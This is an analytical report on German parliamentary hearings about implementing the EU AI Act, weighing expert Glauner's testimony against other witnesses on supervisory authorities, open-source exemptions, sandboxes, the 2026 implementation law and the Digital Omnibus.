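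Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch supported the board and asked for a public register of every AI system that the German state uses. The EU's own database would cover only high-risk systems, which he expected to be a small minority. He and Ehrig also wanted Germany to ban private companies, such as supermarkets and petrol stations, from using biometric identification on people in public places, and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted the same ban for the police. No member asked Glauner about these proposals. His test for a good regulator was whether it thinks innovatively. That leaves out whether it will investigate complaints, which matters more to someone whom a credit-scoring system has wrongly turned down.

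Oliver Suchy, again speaking for the trade unions, disputed that the Act was the obstacle for companies. In his experience, employers and staff were unsure how to organise the use of AI at work. He wanted to oblige companies to assess AI's effects on employees in advance, and argued that better arrangements inside companies would leave supervisors with less to do. In a written statement, Kilian was more cautious about extra national rules, and explained that the clause allowing them existed mainly because Spain wanted to keep rules it already had.

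### Deadlines, testers and staff

Glauner said that companies were making investment decisions for years and even decades ahead. He therefore wanted the government to name the authorities very soon, followed by standards and checklists that companies could rely on. Kilian also warned that the European standards bodies had to finish their technical standards by the summer or autumn of 2025, because most companies had never carried out an assessment of this kind.

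Later events proved them right. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities, partly because of a change of government, according to the IEP's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026). The German chambers of commerce, the DIHK, complained afterwards that essential standards and guides were missing too. The Commission's consultations found both problems across the EU, according to its proposal to simplify the Act, which the Council of the EU published. Glauner and the supporters of regulation had both wanted companies to have the authorities and standards on time.

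Glauner's suggestions for particular agencies were less convincing. He proposed that SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, should run a competition to find the organisations that test AI systems. In SPRIND's competitions, teams race to solve a technical problem and the agency funds the best. But approving a testing body is more like issuing a licence. Any organisation that meets the Act's requirements for independence, competence and insurance can apply, so there is no reason to stop at the best one or two. Kilian wanted to involve Germany's existing accreditation body, which manufacturers already know, and this fits better. Kilian had a business interest in the matter, as Glauner hinted when he named Kilian's company and the TÜV among those positioning themselves for the work. According to Roth-Isigkeit, there were at that point hardly any cases in which the Act would require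 an outside assessment.

Glauner also saw an important role for ZITiS, the federal office that develops technology for the police and intelligence services, in applying the Act within the security authorities. ZITiS has the expertise and could reasonably help the police comply, but it could hardly supervise them, because they are its customers.

Kemmer asked Glauner about Germany's supply of specialist staff. Glauner was fairly optimistic because of new degree programmes, but he wanted most graduates to work in industry and research rather than in supervisory authorities. If the state wanted them, he said, it would have to pay them properly, since it often puts computer scientists with master's degrees in a pay grade below the one for graduates at that level. The advice on pay is sensible but fits poorly with his main proposal, because giving every sector authority its own AI experts takes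 more of them than one central team would. For comparison, Groß expected the Commission's new AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, to have about 100 people.

### Open source and general-purpose models

The AfD's Barbara Benkstein quoted a warning from Glauner's written statement that the Act could weaken open-source AI or make it impossible. He explained that volunteers do much of the work on such projects and have little money, while the Act places very heavy demands on general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. He added that someone should examine whether commercial competitors had influenced the law to bring this about, but offered no evidence that they had.

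LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data sets and models, had shared the underlying worry while the European Parliament was still working on its text. In its *Open letter to EU Parliament*, LAION asked for rules that would support open-source research. The German AI Association was among the letter's supporters.

The law that Parliament had passed two months before the hearing went a long way to meet this concern. The provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties:

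- to keep technical documentation for the authorities
- to give information to companies that build on the model
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- to publish a summary of the training data

A provider is exempt from the first two if it releases the model under an open licence and publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture and information on the model's use.

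The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also evaluate dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A leading chip of 2024, at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need almost 800 years to perform that many. Renting enough chips to finish within a year would cost about 14 to 21 million dollars, at two to three dollars per chip per hour. Volunteers with little money therefore do not train such models, and the companies that do, such as Meta with the largest version of its Llama 3.1, can afford to document them.

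The AI Act also protects smaller contributors. According to *FOSS in der KI Verordnung*, a lawyer's presentation on open source under the Act (Boecker, 2024), people who give away tools that someone else builds into a high-risk system need no written agreement with that system's provider. The Bavarian data protection authority BayLDA (2024) lists open-source AI among the cases where the GDPR can apply even though the AI Act does not.

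So Glauner's forecast was wrong for the volunteers he had in mind. But the exemptions do cause difficulties for others, because they spare the people who could supply information that companies need for compliance. Hacker and colleagues, including Kilian, who testified at this hearing, found in 2025 that companies with high-risk systems had particular difficulty getting this information when they worked with open-source models.

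Glauner suggested public funding for testing open-source projects, which would help with that problem. Germany could do this alone, but only the EU can change the duties themselves.

He also predicted that OpenAI would sooner or later be unable to keep up with open-source innovation. The best evidence for this came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model with public weights that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, about four months after OpenAI first previewed it. But OpenAI's models have remained among the strongest available to the public, and the best models with public weights are still some months behind the leaders. Glauner set no date, so the prediction could still come true. However, his argument was about volunteers, and the strongest challengers so far have been companies with large computing budgets.

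### Will the lawsuits come?

Glauner expected the authorities to be slow and thought the greater danger was a wave of civil suits. He had seen law firms marketing aggressively on LinkedIn, frightening companies about the Act to generate cases. "These suits will come," he said (in translation), and he wanted the courts to gain enough AI expertise to deal with them on equal terms.

Something similar had happened in Germany after January 2022, when a Munich court awarded a man 100 euros because a website had passed his IP address to Google by loading a font from Google's servers. Lawyers then sent demands in bulk to other website owners, typically for about 170 euros.

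That wave depended on the GDPR's right to compensation, which the AI Act lacks. Someone harmed by an AI system has to sue under other law, such as product liability or general damages law, and show that the system caused the harm. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, and competitors may be able to use unfair competition law. Mass claims are possible by these routes, but more difficult than in the font cases.

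There was also little to sue over at first, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply before August 2026. The best-known German suit against an AI company since the hearing was a copyright case unrelated to the Act. The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court found that the company had infringed copyright in song lyrics. Courts need to understand AI for such cases even if the Act leads to no lawsuits, so Glauner's advice on training judges does not depend on his forecast.

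### Monitoring and repeal

Glauner ended his opening statement by saying that the AI Act was not a law of nature. He called for constant monitoring of its effects and wanted lawmakers to adapt it where necessary and repeal it if they had to. When Benkstein asked what this would involve, he said the Act would be out of date as soon as it was adopted. If new uses needed rules, he wanted them written separately for each sector.

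To show how much the law had grown, Glauner said that the first draft had 120 pages and the final version 450. The first figure is about right, but the second appears to come from the widely spaced version that Parliament voted on. The Act takes up 144 pages and more than 83,000 words in the EU's Official Journal, according to the consultant Bicker (2026) in *EU KI-Gesetz*. Those pages hold more text than the draft's did, so comparing 120 pages with 144 understates the growth as much as Glauner overstated it. The number of articles, which rose from 85 to 113, is a fairer measure. The number of recitals doubled from 89 to 180.

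He was right that large language models account for some of this, since the 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. That is good evidence for his claim that AI changes faster than legislation. It also helps justify the Commission's powers under the Act to update parts of it, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold, without a new law.

Glauner told Benkstein that Article 112 obliges member states to carry out an extensive review of their supervision every four years. The article instead binds the Commission, which must consider every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and report every four years on the Act as a whole, including how well supervision works. Member states only have to supply information. Article 70 separately requires them to report every two years on the money and staff of their authorities.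 The mistake is small, but it matters for his proposal because the Bundestag would have to set up any regular check of its own on what the Act costs German companies.

Repeal is further out of the Bundestag's reach, because the Commission would have to propose it and the European Parliament and the Council would have to agree. The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, sooner than the four-year reviews would have led it to, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Most of the Act's duties were due to apply nine months later.

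## The March 2026 hearing: the German implementation act

Germany still had no AI authority in early 2026, when Glauner joined the law professors Philipp Hacker and Christiane Wendehorst at a press briefing on how the country should apply the AI Act. The organisers had hoped to discuss a government bill, but according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the event's background page, Germany had only a ministry draft from September 2025.

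Glauner's tone had softened since 2022. According to the Science Media Center's transcript, he said that some companies had given up on AI altogether because they feared the Act. He told such companies to go ahead, since the bans were manageable. He still complained about the Act's definition of AI, a few lines of law that took 20 or 30 pages to explain in a legal commentary he had worked on. Wendehorst also found the definition hopelessly unclear, but she said it was simply untrue that the Act made AI development in Europe impossible, a claim very close to one Glauner had made to the Bundestag in 2022.

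Glauner proposed a checklist of a few pages for each industry, which he wanted professional associations to help write. He said a company that worked through one could be perhaps 95% sure it was complying. He also feared that German authorities would try to be "more papal than the pope" (in translation) while other countries did not enforce the AI Act at all.

### The government's bill

The bill, Bundestag paper 21/4594, followed on 9 March 2026. It made the Federal Network Agency responsible for supervising AI wherever the bill did not name another authority. The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), kept the main exceptions:

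- Authorities that already monitor products such as medical devices, lifts and toys also monitor the AI in them.
- BaFin supervises AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks, insurers and similar firms.
- The states supervise the AI that their own public bodies use, and the AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising.
- A new three-member chamber at the Network Agency covers sensitive uses such as policing, border control and the courts, except where state bodies are involved.

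Section 5 created a coordination and competence centre at the Network Agency. The centre helps other authorities with difficult decisions when they ask, but cannot give them orders. It also organises their cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions common to all sectors. The agency also receives complaints, acts as the public contact point and must run at least one regulatory sandbox.

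### Ten witnesses and no transcript

The Digital Committee held its hearing on 23 March, three days after the bill's first reading. By now the nominations were public. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026), the CDU/CSU nominated Glauner, Robert Kilian of the German AI Association and Marvin Pawelczyk of Bitkom. The SPD nominated Lajla Fetic, who now worked for the appliedAI Institute for Europe, and Miika Blinn of the consumer federation vzbv. The Greens nominated Jonas Botta, a researcher in public administration, and the Left nominated Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch.

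The committee itself invited the heads of three federal authorities: Klaus Müller of the Federal Network Agency, Claudia Plattner of the Federal Office for Information Security, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the data protection commissioner.

No verbatim record of the hearing has been found. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) refers readers to a video recording for the hearing's results and does not report what Glauner said aloud or who contradicted him. The written statements do show where several witnesses disagreed.

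### The one-stop shop

Glauner began by praising the bill for avoiding gold-plating, the practice of adding national duties to those in the AI Act, and for using the expertise of existing authorities. He called the section 5 centre an interesting step, but argued that the need for it showed that the fragmented structure was "inherently problematic" (in translation). He said a start-up or global AI company deciding which EU country to enter first would find one with a single point of contact far more attractive than one where it must first work out which authorities are responsible.

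Glauner was right about the fragmentation of supervision. Suppose a start-up sells a program that ranks job applicants. If a private company uses it, the Network Agency is responsible. If the Bavarian justice ministry uses it, Bavaria chooses the responsible authority, and Thuringia does the same for its own ministry. If the start-up also sells a bank a program for deciding on loans, it has to deal with BaFin too. Fetic (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, expected Germany to end up with more than a hundred authorities supervising AI, and noted that Spain and Poland had each named one.

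Glauner's point about where companies would go is weaker, because market surveillance authorities check what is sold in their own country, wherever the seller launched it first. A start-up that begins in Spain still has to deal with the German authorities once it sells in Germany. A company that wants early advice might choose a country where first contact with the authorities is easier, but Glauner named no company that had done so.

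The objection is also in tension with his praise, because using existing authorities fragments the structure. In 2024 he had told the committee that no single authority could supervise all AI, and at the press briefing he said that the Network Agency could not answer questions about farming or mechanical engineering. The two views are compatible if companies have one contact and specialists do the checking. The bill partly provided for this by making the Network Agency the central contact point.

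The German AI Association was more positive about the centre, praising it a month before the hearing as the first clear point of contact for companies, especially start-ups (KI Bundesverband, 2026). However, the centre mainly serves other authorities, and the Network Agency's duties towards companies are in other sections. Kilian (2026) wrote in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* that Germany had not created a one-stop shop for supervision but would at least have a national coordinating body.

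Kilian and three other witnesses also proposed a formal way to settle disagreements between authorities, which Glauner did not. Under Kilian's plan, a lead authority, usually the Network Agency, would work out a common interpretation, and any state authority that departed from it would have to explain why. Botta (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, suggested borrowing from the procedure that data protection authorities use under the GDPR. Fetic wanted a formal process for reaching consensus. Pawelczyk (2026), in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, feared a patchwork of 16 state regimes and asked for a lead authority whenever several authorities had powers over the same company.

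Kilian's plan looks the most workable. It leaves the final decision with the states, which probably avoids the constitutional problem of mixed administration discussed in 2024, and it still makes disagreements visible.

Pawelczyk was also more concerned about gold-plating, because German authorities can interpret existing duties more strictly than authorities in neighbouring countries do, even if the law adds no new ones. Glauner had made the same point in his remark about the pope but left it out of his statement.

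### Guidance and staff

Glauner asked the authorities to publish checklists, guidelines for each sector and examples from real cases, and to give companies clear contacts. He now wanted the state to do some of the work he had previously assigned to professional associations. This makes sense because a company will trust a checklist more if it comes from the authority that supervises it. Demand for help was high. Pawelczyk cited a Bitkom survey in which 93% of companies rated the effort of applying the Act as fairly or very high.

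Section 12 of the bill already covered part of this advice by requiring the Network Agency to provide general information and guidance, particularly for small companies and start-ups. Fetic also wanted templates and checklists for small firms. Kilian proposed regular circulars like those BaFin uses to tell banks how it interprets the rules. Circulars would probably help more than checklists, because an authority cannot easily depart from an interpretation it has published.

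Glauner wrote that most of the planned posts were in the higher civil service, so the authorities could in principle recruit experts. Kilian's figures support the first claim. The Network Agency was to get 43 posts, about 33 of them for specialist work, and 23 of those were in the higher service. But at the briefing Glauner had repeated his 2024 complaint about pay, this time naming grade A13, the same grade as a grammar school teacher. A13 is the entry grade of the higher service, so the posts he welcomed in March may come with the pay he had just called very poor. He had also asked for permanent contracts, to stop staff from rotating between industry and the authorities.

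Kilian doubted that 43 posts were enough. Spain's AI authority had about 55 staff for a somewhat narrower range of tasks and a much smaller AI industry.

### Independence and fundamental rights

Glauner's statement did not discuss Botta's main concern, whether the authorities would be independent enough. Germany chose the new chamber, made up of the Network Agency's president and vice-presidents, to supervise the sensitive uses that the Act reserves for data protection authorities or equally independent bodies.

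Botta doubted that the chamber was a separate authority, because it shared its leadership, staff and resources with the agency. He also questioned whether a country may create a new body for this purpose. The German wording of the Act suggests that the body must already exist, though he conceded that other language versions are more open. Even if a new body is allowed, he added, the bill gave the chamber no budget of its own and did not require its members to know data protection law. He concluded that the chamber violated EU law and that the data protection authorities should do the job.

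At the press briefing, Hacker had said that the plan might be unlawful and that many other member states had given these areas to their data protection authorities. Fetic wanted to make the chamber more independent. Kilian defended it because it resembled the agency's existing decision-making chambers and spared Germany from building a new authority. That is a good practical argument, but not a reply to Botta's third point. Under the final law, the chamber acts completely independently and takes no instructions, but it has no separate budget.

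The witnesses also disagreed about the bill's complete exemption of public bodies from fines. Botta thought it unlawful, because the Act lets member states decide to what extent they fine authorities, whereas the GDPR lets them decide "whether and to what extent". The difference in wording gives this reading some support, though "to what extent" could include not at all. Fetic welcomed the exemption because fear of fines might stop authorities from trying useful systems, but wanted it combined with thorough advice and training. The exemption stayed in the law.

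Someone who believes that an AI system has broken the rules can complain to the Network Agency, which passes the complaint on and tells the complainant who now has it. This falls short of the 2024 request by Blinn's federation that the agency stay in contact throughout. Fetic also wanted the agency to search complaints for patterns and publish the results. The committee added only that the complaints system must be easy to find and use, including for people with disabilities.

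### What a sandbox offers

Glauner thought sandboxes could be useful but often achieved little. He wrote that they do not reduce the Act's requirements and that authorities can only refrain from imposing penalties, which leaves many start-ups with a lot of work for limited benefit. He cited experience in other countries without naming the countries.

Article 57 of the Act confirms the first part. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act. It remains liable for any damage it causes, and its product must still meet the requirements before sale.

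Besides protection from fines, companies get a final report from the authority on what they did and learned. As Kilian explained, they can use it as evidence when they have to show that their system complies. Inspectors and testing bodies must give such reports positive weight, to a reasonable extent, to speed up the assessment. Article 59 also lets companies reuse personal data collected for another purpose, which could matter more than a waived fine to a start-up developing medical AI. The project must serve an important public interest and meet strict conditions.

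Glauner's doubts about demand are still reasonable. Kilian reported that the use of sandboxes for financial technology varied greatly between countries, partly because companies feared drawing a regulator's attention too early. He wanted a separate team to run the sandbox, and to measure its success by how many companies completed the programme. He also wanted companies to receive free guidance until they finished their conformity assessment. This would address Glauner's complaint about effort without weakening the requirements.

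Fetic wanted sandboxes to have enough money for actual testing, arguing that legal advice alone would not attract innovators. She also valued sandboxes for what authorities learn from them. Botta considered the idea proven in finance, but expected a single sandbox to have few places and wanted priority for projects that serve the public.

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They must submit a plan, and if they get no answer within 30 days, they may go ahead. Kilian welcomed this as a help to small firms under pressure to reach the market. Botta warned that overworked authorities might let poorly checked tests through, and asked whether an acknowledgement of receipt would count as an answer, a term the final law does not define.

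### The assessment office for security agencies

Glauner's most specific request was for permanent funding and staff for ABOS, a planned office for assessing the algorithms that police and other security agencies use. ABOS would be part of ZITiS, the security agencies' technology office, for which he had already seen a role in 2024. The bill's explanatory notes mentioned ABOS as a possible source of expertise for the section 5 centre. Glauner argued that assessing such systems takes secure facilities and practical experience, and that one specialised office would avoid duplicate tests. He pointed out that the federal budget had no separate money for ABOS.

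An office that gives technical advice needs permanent staff, so the request is sensible if Germany wants ABOS. But ABOS would assess agencies that are ZITiS's customers, so the supervisory chamber would need other experts to check its advice. Glauner did not discuss this conflict. Section 5 of the final law lets the centre consult federal authorities and outside experts but does not name ABOS, and none of the Digital Committee's amendments funded the office.

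### The law as passed

On 10 June 2026 the committee recommended an amended bill. According to its report, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted in favour, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained. The AfD objected to extra costs of 49 million euros a year and to dividing responsibility among six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens found the supervision too weak, and the Left doubted that the chamber was independent.

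The Bundestag passed the bill the next day. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the vote because companies would now know who was responsible for what. The law is dated 22 July and appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 28 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities.

In a resolution passed with the law, the Bundestag (2026) said that Germany should continue to pursue a one-stop shop within its federal system. It also asked for regular checks on whether the Network Agency's advice was efficient and practical. Several of the changes resemble Glauner's advice, but other witnesses had asked for similar things:

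| Glauner's advice | What the Bundestag adopted | Others with similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| A one-stop shop | A resolution to keep pursuing the goal, with the many authorities left in place | Kilian, Fetic, Pawelczyk |
| Checklists and guidelines | A new task for the centre: training, general information and non-binding recommendations for inspections | Kilian, Fetic, Pawelczyk |
| Clear contacts | Publication of the authorities' tasks and contact addresses on the Network Agency's website | Pawelczyk |
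| Continuous evaluation of the AI Act | Government reviews of the German authorities after 18 months and three years | Fetic, for the agency's advice |

The committee does not credit any of these changes to a named witness in its report. The SPD traced another change, a joint committee of federal and state authorities, to a practical test of the bill with authorities and companies. The Greens complained that the amendments did not adequately take up the witnesses' advice. Some of the wording is closer to Fetic's statement than to Glauner's. Fetic had drafted a clause requiring the Network Agency to develop performance indicators for its advice, and the resolution calls for almost the same thing.

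The joint committee is also weaker than Kilian, Botta, Fetic and Pawelczyk wanted. Authorities can discuss real cases there, but the results do not bind them. The new reviews cover only how the German authorities work, whereas Glauner wanted lawmakers to question the AI Act itself.

### The Digital Omnibus

Glauner hoped that the EU would cut bureaucracy and double regulation through the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 mainly gave companies more time. According to Kilian, it tied the duties for high-risk systems to the technical standards that companies need to comply. For uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the duties would begin six months after the standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would begin twelve months after the standards were available, and no later than 2 August 2028.

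By June 2026 the Council had approved an amended text in principle, and the EU planned to finish the procedure before 2 August. The Bundestag committee's report describes only the changes that affected the German bill and does not give the agreed dates for the high-risk duties. One change lets companies test AI in regulated products in real conditions outside a sandbox. The Act had allowed such testing only for the uses in Annex III.

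The other change comes closer to what Glauner had argued since 2021. It moves machinery into the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, whose AI falls under their sector's own law. The maker of a factory robot would then find the requirements for its AI in the EU's machinery rules. High-risk AI would still face health and safety requirements, which the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add to those rules. The change reduces the double regulation that Glauner had criticised, though the committee's report does not link it to him. The report also mentions no such change for medical devices, where his complaint was better founded.
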